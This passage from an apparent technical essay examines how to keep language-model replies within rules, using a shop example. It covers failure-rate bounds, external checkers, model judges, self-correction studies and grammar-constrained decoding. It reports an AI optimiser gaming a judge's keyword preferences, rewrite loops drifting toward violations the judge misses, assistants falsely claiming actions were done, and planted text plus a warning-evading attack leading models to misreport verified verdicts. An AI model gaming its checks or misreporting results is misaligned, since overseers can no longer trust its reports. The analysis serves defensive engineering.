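A shop can't prove that every message has a reasonable chance of success, but it can run the whole loop on a sample of messages and count how often it fails to finish. Suppose it never fails in *n* independent trials. If the true failure rate were *q*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance is 5 per cent:

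$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. About 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 support one below 0.1 per cent, but no number of clean trials can show that the rate is zero.

*Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model reads a short description of a software project and picks features from a catalogue with strict rules, such as "choose exactly one of these databases". Ordinary code checks each choice and returns the errors, and the model revises, using up to 150 model calls per project. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, all 37 projects ended with no rules broken.

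Ibrahim reports this impressive result as 100 per cent convergence. With no failures in 37 projects, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/37), or 7.8 per cent, so the result is compatible with a loop that fails on about one project in thirteen. At that rate, a shop that sends 1,000 replies a day would need a fallback for the 78 that run out of attempts.

Even 7.8 per cent is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and typical of what the system will meet. The 37 descriptions came from the study, not from customers, and they fall into eleven families, each with a shared catalogue, so one awkward catalogue could cause several failures. The shop cannot lower the figure by running one message 3,000 times. Those runs would show how reliably the loop handles that message, but they count as a single trial for predicting how it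 will handle other customers.

Ibrahim's results with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, show that a clean record can be misleading. The model finished 35 of the 37 projects. Both failures were among the five record-keeping projects, where the catalogue was larger and offered more choices. It finished all 32 projects in the other ten families. Someone who had tested only those ten families would have calculated an upper bound of 8.9 per cent on the failure rate. That bound would have been correct for the kinds of project tested but useless for predicting results on the record-keeping projects, where two of five failed.

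The figure also stops applying if the model changes. The 37 clean runs all used Nemotron 3 Ultra with a particular prompt, catalogue and checker, and Llama failed twice on the same projects. Even an updated version of the same model may fail on messages that the old one handled, though it may be better on average. Priami's method for estimating a model's behaviour from samples requires a fixed model version, context, sampling method and set of tools.

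A developer may not notice that the model version has changed. Woodcock and colleagues requested a model by the general name "gpt-5.6" and recorded that the service returned "gpt-5.6-sol", because a general name can point to a different model later. The shop should request a specific version where the supplier offers one, log the version the service returns, and rerun its tests when that version changes. It can reuse the old test messages, but its count of clean trials restarts at zero.

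New kinds of input can raise the failure rate even if the model, rules and checker stay the same. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of the shop's messages were hard, and 7.3 per cent of all messages remained unresolved after three attempts. If a faulty batch of kettles led to many refund demands and doubled the share of hard messages to 20 per cent, 14.6 per cent of all messages would remain unresolved.

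## What a check outside the model can guarantee

Although tests can't show that a model never fails, the shop can promise that no reply breaks a rule without knowing the model's failure rate at all. Suppose a program stands between the model and the customer and sends a reply only if a sound checker has accepted it. Then:

1. The checker has accepted every reply that reaches a customer.
2. A sound checker accepts only replies that obey the rule.
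3. So every reply that reaches a customer obeys the rule.

None of these steps depends on how the model behaves, so the conclusion holds even if the supplier swaps in a worse model, a customer finds a prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave, or a bug makes it write random characters. In each case, the checker rejects more drafts and more customers get the stock reply, which somebody has checked in advance.

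### How the premises fail

The argument is valid, so a violation can reach a customer only if one of its premises is false. In practice, the premises are false fairly often.

A checker tests the rule as written, which may not be the rule its author meant. For example, a perfect check for strings shaped like email addresses still accepts "m dot keller at example dot com". *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's field report on running automated systems for improving prompts, mostly for contract review, describes a worse case. One program labelled contract clauses by searching human reviewers' feedback for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked its mandatory tax clauses. The model under test correctly reported the missing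 clauses and lost marks for it, so the system deleted the tax rules from the prompt it was meant to improve.

Some outputs never reach the checker. Amazon's cloud service offers Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to compare a model's answers with a company's written policy. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that two of the three interfaces require developers to tag the text they want checked. If a developer forgets the tags, the request succeeds without running the checks, and the only sign is a usage counter at zero. Even when the checks run, they only return findings, and the customer's application has to decide whether to block the response. AWS's advice on this is inconsistent. Its table of recommended actions tells developers to block a response that still fails after several rewrites, but its diagram of the rewrite loop ends with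 "Return best response with warning", which lets the failing response through.

A checker that crashes can have the same effect as one that never ran. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a model that rewrote prompts replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the program couldn't read, and the program silently scored everything 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. The shop's program should treat a missing or unreadable verdict as a rejection.

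The remaining premise is that the customer receives the same text the checker accepted. Suppose the model writes "We will write to you at {contact}", the checker finds no address, and the mail program then fills in the placeholder. The reply now contains Ms Keller's address, even though every component worked as designed. The same problem arises if a model translates the accepted draft or adds a friendly closing line, so the check has to come after every step that can change the text.

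*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies systems in which a model translates a question into a logical formula, a program called a solver decides the formula and issues a certificate that another program can verify, and a model then puts the result into words. The certificate covers the solver's verdict but not the sentence that the user reads. Huang and Deng gave five open-weight models a verified verdict to report and planted misleading text, such as a claim that the result was out of date, either in the formula or in a note beside it. In 61 per cent of 480 trials, the model's answer to the user was the opposite of the verified result. In over half of those cases, the model restated the verdict correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, so a program that compared only the restated verdict with the real one would have missed the error.

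Warning the models about untrusted text cut the rate of misreported verdicts to 14 per cent, but an attack written to get around the warning brought it back to 43 per cent. The models were small (8 to 20 billion parameters), and without planted text they almost never misreported a verdict. Larger models may do much better, but the certificate doesn't prevent misreporting by a model of any size, because it covers only the verdict and not the model's report of it.

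### Detecting a wrong answer and supplying the right one

Huang and Deng also show when such errors can be prevented. A monitor is a program that compares the model's stated conclusion with the solver's verdict and rejects mismatches. They call it complete if it rejects every wrong conclusion, and sound if it never rejects a right one. (The shop would call their "complete" monitor a sound checker.) An enforcer is a program that replaces the model's conclusion with its own, and it is sound if that conclusion is always correct. Huang and Deng prove that a sound and complete monitor exists exactly when a sound enforcer does.

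For example, suppose the question in the shop is whether Ms Keller has a refund on record, and the verdict is the result of the database query.

- Given an enforcer, the shop can build a monitor. It computes the right answer, compares it with the model's, and rejects the model's answer if they differ.
- Given a monitor, the shop can build an enforcer. It hands the monitor the answer "yes". If the monitor accepts, the answer is yes, and if it rejects, the answer is no.

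Both constructions require the verdict to settle the answer. If the database doesn't record refunds agreed by phone, no program that reads only the database can tell a true "yes" from a false one, so neither the monitor nor the enforcer exists.

A shop with a perfect checker for a yes-or-no question doesn't need the model to answer it. The program can supply the answer directly, so planted text has no effect on the answer. Huang and Deng recommend this wherever possible.

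The theorem assumes that the formula captures the question, that the solver is right, and that there are only two possible answers. A whole reply to Ms Keller, however, could take any of thousands of acceptable forms, and a checker that recognises all of them still can't write one. It can reject the model's draft and send the stock reply. For open-ended text, a perfect checker therefore provides the release guarantee, but the completion guarantee would have to come from the model.

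### What an acceptance establishes

Everything so far depends on the checker being sound, and checkers differ greatly in how far their acceptance can be trusted. The table lists the most dependable first.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | How a violation gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or schema check | The text has, or lacks, a form that somebody described | The same content appears in a different form |
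| Compiler or test suite | The code follows the language's rules, or gives the right results on the cases tested | The code is wrong on an untested case |
| Logic solver that works from a model's translation | The translated claims follow from the written rules | The translation is wrong or leaves something out |
| Another model as judge | The judge found no violation | The judge overlooks it or excuses it |
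| The model that wrote the text | The model found no fault in its own work | The model misses the fault again |

Checkers near the top are dependable partly because they test for simpler things. A schema check can prove that a reply has an order-number field containing eight digits, but not that the digits are correct. Wahi used a pattern search to catch prompts that told a model to read files or run commands, and points out that it could catch only the phrasings somebody had thought of. The shop can sometimes avoid this problem by adopting a stricter rule that a program can check fully, such as a ban on the "@" sign and the word "refund". That ban would reject more acceptable replies and would still miss paraphrases such as "you won't be out of pocket".

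Compilers also check a limited property exactly. A compiler for a typed language rejects a program that adds a date to a customer's name, whatever its inputs, but accepts one that calculates every refund wrongly. Tests check results, but only for the inputs someone chose, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong, as a few did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A proof checker such as Isabelle covers every input, provided that the theorem states the property that matters.

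### Logic applied to a translation

Automated Reasoning checks are meant to bring this kind of certainty to ordinary prose. In AWS's example, an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the assistant answers that the employee is eligible. Models translate the exchange into premises (full-time is true, months of service are 24) and a claim (eligible for parental leave is true). A logic engine then tests whether the claim follows from the premises and the company's rules. If it does, the result is "valid", which AWS describes as "mathematically proven correct" given the premises and the rules.

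The proof is valid, but it applies to the translation rather than the original text. If the translation models disagree about what a sentence means, the service returns "translation ambiguous" and the application can ask the user to clarify. Developers can also set a minimum confidence for the translation, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Neither precaution catches the error when the models confidently agree on a wrong reading.

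Claims that the service fails to translate are easier to miss. AWS warns that a "valid" result covers only the translated claims, and the service lists the others separately as unverified. Suppose the shop's reply reads "Your kettle is within its two-year warranty, and you won't be out of pocket." The policy may have a variable for the warranty but none for the promise about being out of pocket. The result could then be "valid" even though the reply breaks rule B. If nothing in the reply matches the policy, the service returns "no translations", and AWS suggests sending the reply without this check or relying on other filters.

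A careful developer would release a reply only when the result is "valid" and the list of untranslated claims is empty. This prevents untranslated claims from getting through unchecked, but it also rejects harmless statements that the policy has no variables for. A claim could still be mistranslated, and the chance of that depends on a model.

### Judges that are models

For rule B, the shop will usually need another model as its checker. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this job. They built 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. To plant a violation, they replaced one of the agent's guidelines with an incompatible version and had a model write a reply that followed it. Each model being tested then received the original guidelines and had to decide, for every turn, which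 guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it.

| Judge | Violations found (lowest to highest of the three domains) | Conversations judged entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is a harsh measure, since one wrong guideline in 17 turns makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The violations were also unusually hard to detect, because Yang and colleagues kept a planted violation only if a different model judge had missed it. These judges would probably miss fewer violations in ordinary traffic, and newer models may do better still. But an attacker, or a rewrite loop that keeps going until something passes, also selects for violations that judges miss.

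Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that it was too strict with compliant replies, for example requiring exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It was also too lenient with violations. In the airline conversations, it accepted agents who kept talking when the guideline required them to transfer the customer to a person. In 180 of the 256 missed violations they examined, GPT-5 had matched the reply to the wrong guideline. This is encouraging for the shop, because a judge that answers only one question ("does this reply promise a refund?") has no other guideline to match the reply to.

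Better instructions for the judge may not help much. Wahi spent several rounds rewriting the guide for a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5, adding tighter definitions and explicit rules for known defects. Exact agreement with the reference scores began at 46.3 per cent and, after four such revisions, stood at 42.6. It then rose to 51.9 per cent when Wahi changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The judge's leniency could be startling. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. (Most of the reference scores came from a model that Wahi had calibrated against human experts, so the percentages are rough.)

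Wahi's remedy was to let the judge reject a change but never overrule a mechanical check. The shop can combine its checkers in the same way and release a reply only if all of them accept it. The pattern search for addresses then keeps whatever guarantee it had, even if the judge for rule B is poor.

### Asking the model to check itself

Early studies found that using the same model as writer and judge worked badly for reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round and to 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round. The models couldn't reliably tell when an answer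 was already right, so they replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics rose to 97.5 per cent.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. Its dataset marks the first mistake, if any, in each of 2,186 worked solutions. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9 per cent of the time. Models usually fixed a mistake once they were told where it was. This is a good argument for a checker outside the model, because models in 2023 had more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them.

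Huang and colleagues also doubted some of the reported successes. *Self-Refine* had improved results on a task that required text to include a long list of concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of the concepts, and the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent for the published loop. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1 per cent. A shop that repeatedly sends the same correction should probably add it to the standing instructions.

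These results come from models that are three years old, and newer models are better at finding faults. In the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and by Yen and colleagues, some newer models repaired many faults without being told what was wrong. In Vasileva's tests, though, self-checking barely helped GPT-5.5 follow long lists of rules and didn't help Claude Opus 4.7. So the blanket claim in the 2023 title no longer holds. But a model's approval of its own reply is still weak evidence that the reply complies, because whatever led the model to write "you won't be out of pocket" may also lead it to approve the phrase.

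### A test close to rule B

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that promise things they can't do. For example, an assistant that can't act after the conversation ends says "I'll remind you tomorrow", and the user relies on it. Promising a refund that no record supports is a very similar problem. In both cases the sentence may be polite and fluent, but whether it is acceptable depends on facts outside it.

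The checker uses a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract every promise about the future from the reply. The model isn't told what tools the assistant has. Ordinary code then checks nearly all of these promises against the assistant's actual tools to determine whether the assistant could keep them. The same model also looks for false claims that something has already been done, such as "Reminder set". If the checker finds a failure, the assistant rewrites the reply once, with instructions to promise nothing that it hasn't already arranged.

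Tang and colleagues tried this on 293 requests with four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| | Failures before | Change after detect-and-rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | −42.5 points |
| With a scheduling tool | 14.8% | −12.5 points |

These improvements are large, but refusals of requests the assistant could have served also rose, by 0.8 points with the scheduler and 5.0 points with a memory tool. Firm instructions in the prompt reduced failures by nearly as much without tools (40.6 points). With the scheduler, they reduced failures by only 4.4 points and added 8.8 points of needless refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol itself failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies without tools, so the checker has much less to fix in a stronger model.

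About 3.4 per cent of replies without tools still failed the checker after the rewrite. A gate that sent a stock reply in those cases would bring detected failures to zero, but it wouldn't stop failures that the checker misses. The same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results, so a rewrite that still made the promise, but in wording the checker missed, would count as a success.

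Measured against 400 human labels from two annotators, the checker found 92 per cent of the failures, and 69 per cent of the replies it flagged were real failures. If those rates applied to the assistants without tools, the checker would catch failures in roughly 32 of every 100 replies and miss them in another 3, which would never be sent for rewriting. This is only an estimate, because the labelled sample deliberately included extra positive cases. The weakest component was promise detection, which rule B depends on most. The model found a promise in only 69 per cent of the replies in which the annotators had marked one. The annotators agreed very closely on how to classify a reply, so the task is clear enough for people to do consistently.

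### What a missed violation costs

Suppose 80 per cent of the model's attempts obey rule B, and the checker catches 95 per cent of violations and never rejects a reply that obeys the rule. The 95 per cent is about Gemini 3 Pro's best result in *CompliBench*. Out of 100 first drafts, 20 break the rule, and the checker catches 19 of them and misses one.

If the shop allows further attempts, and each has the same chances as the first, the 19 rejected messages go round again:

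| Attempts allowed | Customer gets a good reply | Customer gets a violation | Customer gets the stock reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.00% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 1.19% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| No limit | 98.8% | 1.23% | 0% |

Retries are very good at replacing stock replies with useful ones. They don't make the released replies any safer. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt complies and *m* the chance that the checker misses a violation. The share of violations among accepted replies is

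$$\frac{(1-c)\,m}{c + (1-c)\,m} = \frac{0.01}{0.81} \approx 1.23\%$$

and the number of attempts doesn't appear in it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* derives the same ratio for chains of reasoning steps and draws the same conclusion: more retries make it less likely that the loop gives up, but only a better model or a better checker lowers the error rate of what it accepts.

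At a thousand replies a day, 1.23 per cent is about twelve unsupported promises, compared with 200 without a checker. The checker is well worth having, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

The calculation also makes the loop look better than it is, because it treats all messages alike. In the mixture used earlier, 90 per cent of messages are easy (95 per cent of attempts comply) and 10 per cent are hard (10 per cent comply). With the same checker, 0.7 per cent of customers receive a violation if the model gets one attempt, 1.4 per cent if it gets three, and 3.3 per cent if there is no limit.

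Nearly all of the increase comes from the hard messages. On each attempt at a hard message, the model has a 10 per cent chance of complying and a 4.5 per cent chance of writing a violation that the checker misses. The loop runs until one of these happens, so 31 per cent of hard messages end in a violation. An unlimited loop with an imperfect checker is therefore most dangerous on the messages the model handles worst. Limiting the number of attempts protects customers as well as saving money.

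Adding another judge helps less than it might seem, because the judges' mistakes are probably correlated. If one model misclassifies a promise as politeness, another is likely to do the same. Two judges that each miss 5 per cent of violations would together miss 0.25 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but they will probably miss more.

### Learning what the judge accepts

So far the checker's misses have been a matter of luck. In a loop that sends feedback, they can become a target.

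In a case Wahi describes, a model judge scored an assistant's explanations of its findings, and another model, the optimiser, kept rewriting the assistant's prompt to raise the score. The judge favoured certain keywords. Nobody told the optimiser this, but it eventually produced a prompt that made the assistant open every explanation with boilerplate full of those words. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the assistant was no better at finding defects.

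This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose the judge for rule B detects "We will refund your £40" as a violation but not "We'll make sure this doesn't cost you anything". A correction that quotes the offending sentence makes similar sentences less probable and other replies to an angry customer more probable. Some of those replies obey the rule, and some break it in words the judge doesn't detect. The loop stops at the first draft the judge accepts, whether or not that draft obeys the rule. Each further rejection removes more of the violations the judge can detect, but not the others.

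Wahi's own system had this weakness. It allowed three attempts at each change and kept the earlier objections in view, and Wahi admits that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be more likely to win the judge's approval. The system's automatic safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. In six of those cases, the judge had approved a change that then made performance worse, once from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This evidence comes from one engineer's experience with one family of models and mostly small test sets, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

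Three attempts at one reply give the model little opportunity to learn what a judge tends to accept. The danger is greater if the shop spends months adjusting its prompts and corrections to raise the acceptance rate, because the shop itself is then optimising for what the judge accepts.

Some developers also train the model on the judge's verdicts. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an assessor decides whether a response is safe and which policies it breaks, and a separate model rewrites the unsafe ones. During training, the rewriter produced many candidate rewrites, and the assessor was used to choose good and bad examples from them. The finished system checks each rewrite with the same assessor and sends a fixed refusal if none passes within the allowed number of attempts.

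The assessor accepted 99.1 per cent of flagged responses after one rewrite and at least 99.9 per cent within three. Bei and colleagues also had two outside models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, score single rewrites from 1 to 4 on safety, helpfulness, and how much legitimate information they preserved. They counted a rewrite as good if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied, and 76.8 per cent did.

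The detailed scores suggest that the gap between the assessor's 99.1 per cent and the outside judges' 76.8 per cent comes mostly from information and helpfulness, not from a rewriter that had learned to fool its assessor. Safety averaged 3.98 out of 4. A rewrite that fails on safety scores 2 or less and so loses at least two points, which means that at most about 1 per cent can have failed. Nearly all of the shortfall must come from the other two scores, which averaged 3.50 for information and 2.84 for helpfulness. The assessor's figure measures whether a rewrite is safe enough to release, and the judges' figure measures whether it is also worth reading. These are close to measures of the two promises, release and completion, and a loop can do very well on one and only fairly well on the other.

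The 99.1 per cent still can't be treated as a safety rate, because it leaves out every unsafe response that the assessor failed to flag. On WildGuardMix, one of the five test sets, the assessor scored about 0.75 for detecting unsafe responses, where 1 is perfect. The outside judges make the result believable because their scores were not used to train the rewriter.

The shop can get the same benefit by having an employee read a random sample of accepted replies. At the 1.23 per cent rate calculated above, 300 replies would contain about four violations, enough to show that the judge misses some. If the shop then rewrites its prompt to fix those four, it will need a fresh sample to find out whether the new prompt prevents violations in general or only those particular promises.

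## Constraining the text as it is generated, or editing it by program

A checker can reject a reply only after the model has written it. A program can also enforce a rule during generation, by removing forbidden tokens before the system picks the next one, or afterward, by editing the finished draft. Compliance then no longer depends on how the model responds to a correction, but someone has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it.

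### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding relies on a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are valid. Before each token, a program takes four steps:

1. It reads the text so far. A lexer groups the characters into units such as numbers, words and brackets, and a parser tracks where those units stand in the grammar, including which brackets are still open.
2. It finds every token that could come next and still leave some way to finish a valid text.
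3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the system draws from them as usual.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for sums such as 1+2 or (1+2)+3. After "1", the program allows "+", because "1+2" is valid, but removes ")", because no bracket is open. After "(1", it allows ")". Deciding which tokens to allow is harder than this example suggests, because tokens don't line up with the grammar's units. A token may be half a word or two closing brackets.

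Write *w* for the text so far, *A*(*w*) for the set of allowed tokens and *p* for the model's own probabilities. The new probability of a token *v* is

$$q(v \mid w) = \frac{p(v \mid w)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A(w)]}{\alpha(w)}, \qquad \alpha(w) = \sum_{v \in A(w)} p(v \mid w)$$

The bold 1 equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other. The divisor α is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens. In the earlier four-word example, "all", "the", "your" and "that" had probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. If the grammar allows only "your" and "that", α is .23, and their probabilities become about .65 and .35.

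Unlike a correction, the mask leaves "all" with no chance whatever.

### What the mask guarantees

At every step, the program removes each token that would make a valid text impossible, so the text so far can always be continued into a valid one. It also removes the end marker until the text is complete. So if the model stops by drawing the end marker, the text is valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a short formal proof of this.

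The argument holds only if the mask is correct, and real masks have had faults. Testing every token from scratch would take seconds per step, so practical systems use error-prone shortcuts. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) introduced a decoder called GreatGramma and reported that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs. Bhat and colleagues then examined GreatGramma in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found that it could accept the end marker in the middle of an unfinished unit. They fixed the bug and proved that the new version allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid text. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the grammar ignore some separator between units, such as a line break. This may exclude languages like Python and YAML, where spacing carries meaning.

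Like a schema check, even a perfect mask guarantees only the form of the output, so a valid JSON object could still contain the wrong order number or an unsupported promise. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also warns that masking doesn't guarantee that generation will finish.

Services limit the number of tokens a model can generate, so a JSON object may be cut off before its closing bracket. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, had nine small open models answer school mathematics questions in JSON. The mask raised one model's share of readable outputs from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but another model reached only 88.4 per cent. If the mask was working properly, the second model's unreadable outputs were probably cut off at the token limit.

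A grammar can prevent this by also limiting length. If every valid text has at most 800 characters, and every token adds at least one character, the model must finish within 800 tokens plus an end marker. The shop would then always get a complete object, although it might not be a useful one.

There is no guarantee if the program only discourages bad tokens. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) tests a controller that starts with small changes to the token scores and uses stronger measures, including masking, as the risk of malformed output grows. Valid JSON on the first attempt rose from 56.7 to 76.7 per cent, but almost a quarter of first attempts were still invalid.

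Masking also needs adjustment for diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, check after each proposed insertion whether the remaining gaps can be filled validly, and reject the insertion if they can't. They guarantee a valid result "up to sampling timeouts". Their check also assumes that a gap can hold text of any length, although the model may have room for only a few tokens.

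### Which rules fit a grammar

Part of rule A is easy to enforce this way. The ban on the @ sign suggested earlier is a very simple grammar, and a mask for it would keep m.keller@example.com out of every reply, whatever the customer wrote. It would not block a spelled-out version of the address.

Rule B is about meaning, which a grammar can't capture, and a mask on the word "refund" would still allow paraphrases. A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that models can find them easily. The researchers asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then made both words impossible to generate and allowed ten alternatives, such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by only about 6 to 9 points, so the models could usually still express their verdict. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering prohibited content, since a model can still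 answer without the prohibited word. It's a problem for rule B, because a model could still make the promise in other words.

The shop needs either access to the model's token probabilities or a supplier that applies the mask. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) could impose four formats on OpenAI's models but only JSON on the Claude and Grok models they tested.

### How masking distorts the choice

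A mask can change how often the model produces each valid text. Suppose that, without the mask, the model starts its reply to Ms Keller with "We will" 90 per cent of the time, but nine-tenths of those replies go on to use wording that the grammar forbids. The other 10 per cent of replies start with "A colleague", and all of them are valid.

| | A: "We will" | B: "A colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model starts this way | 90% | 10% |
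| Share of continuations that are valid | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of a valid text of this kind | 9% | 10% |
| Share among all valid texts | 47% | 53% |
| Share with masking | 90% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and the shop discarded the invalid replies, 19 of every 100 would remain, and nine of those (47 per cent) would start with "We will". With the mask, 90 per cent of replies start that way, because the mask can't block "We will" when some valid replies begin with it. When the model later reaches the forbidden wording, the mask blocks it and leaves only the valid continuations, which originally had a 10 per cent chance.

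In general, masking multiplies the probability of a valid text *z* by a factor that depends on the path the model takes to it:

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}$$

Here α₁ to α_T are the shares of probability on allowed tokens at steps 1 to T. Texts of kind A have one step where the share is 0.1, so their total probability rises from 0.09 to 0.9. Texts of kind B have a share of 1 at every step, so their total stays at 0.10. The mask therefore raises the probability of texts that come close to breaking the rule.

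To get the correct proportions, a program must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish a valid text. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this chance future validity. It is 0.1 for "We will" and 1 for "A colleague", so the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which restores the 47 per cent share for "We will". Calculating future validity exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the valid endings, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

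The distortion can be extreme. Nie and colleagues measured it as the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of texts, from 0 (no distortion) to 1 (the maximum). It is about 0.43 in the shop example, and it reached 0.996 with the Qwen3-8B model on grammars of balanced brackets.

Discarding invalid drafts and generating new ones, as in a rewrite loop without the corrections, avoids the distortion if the checker is sound. But in this example it would take more than five drafts on average to get each valid reply, whereas masking takes one.

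### Whether masking makes answers worse

All the texts in the example are valid, so the distortion doesn't affect the guarantee. It could affect quality, though, and papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, report large losses. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return the answer in a JSON object with a single field. With masking, it returned 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

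One study tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on a set of competition mathematics problems to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Describing the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points. Enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points.

Their remedy is to let the model write a draft freely, put the draft in the context, and apply the mask only to a second version. The draft makes both the required symbols and the intended answer more probable, so the mask has less to change. Compared with masking alone, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on school mathematics from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent and the largest's from 86.4 to 95.2. On the competition problems, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 47.6 to 58.6 per cent, still below the 76.0 per cent that model scored with a plain prompt and no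 mask.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, prove that masking does no harm under certain conditions. They fix the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning that the model has already written, and assume that the grammar allows the correct answer *Y*\*. The formula above then gives

$$q(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T} \ge p(Y^*)$$

because no α is greater than one. The correct answer is at least as probable with the mask as without it.

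This is consistent with the distortion, because the proof compares masking with a single free attempt, in which an invalid text counts as a failure, and not with the best way of choosing among valid texts. Suppose the correct answer is the whole of branch B. The model writes it 10 per cent of the time with or without a mask, so by the proof's comparison the mask does no harm. But a loop that discarded invalid drafts would return it 53 per cent of the time.

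The proof also assumes that the reasoning is the same with and without the mask, and this assumption matters more in practice. When a format has only an answer field and the mask applies from the first token, the model has nowhere to write out its working. Without the mask, it can ignore the format and work through the problem first. This probably explains much of the loss that Reddy and colleagues found, which the proof doesn't rule out. Nguyen and colleagues say that constraints on reasoning can help or hurt. In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of four names. With constraints in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8 per cent when it reasoned inside the JSON and 65.2 per cent when it reasoned freely and then wrote the JSON.

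The two groups also scored answers differently. In their breakdown of the losses, Reddy and colleagues counted whether the answer was correct. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, even if it was correct JSON inside the marks that models often put around code. With constraints, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 0 to 86.7 per cent, mostly because its share of readable outputs rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent. Constraining the answer itself sometimes helped more than constraining its format. Llama3-8B's score on the names task rose from 53.6 to 71.0 per cent when a mask required exactly four letters, but didn't rise when only the JSON format was enforced.

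Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request for a format. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Their formats included a field for reasoning, which may be why the mask did much less harm than in Reddy and colleagues' test. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the request alone. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost about 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, a different data format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. This problem did not occur with JSON.

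Most of these models are small, and the shop's replies don't involve competition mathematics, so the shop can probably use a JSON mask with little loss of quality. It should let the model generate its reasoning before the mask applies, and test the exact model and format it intends to use.

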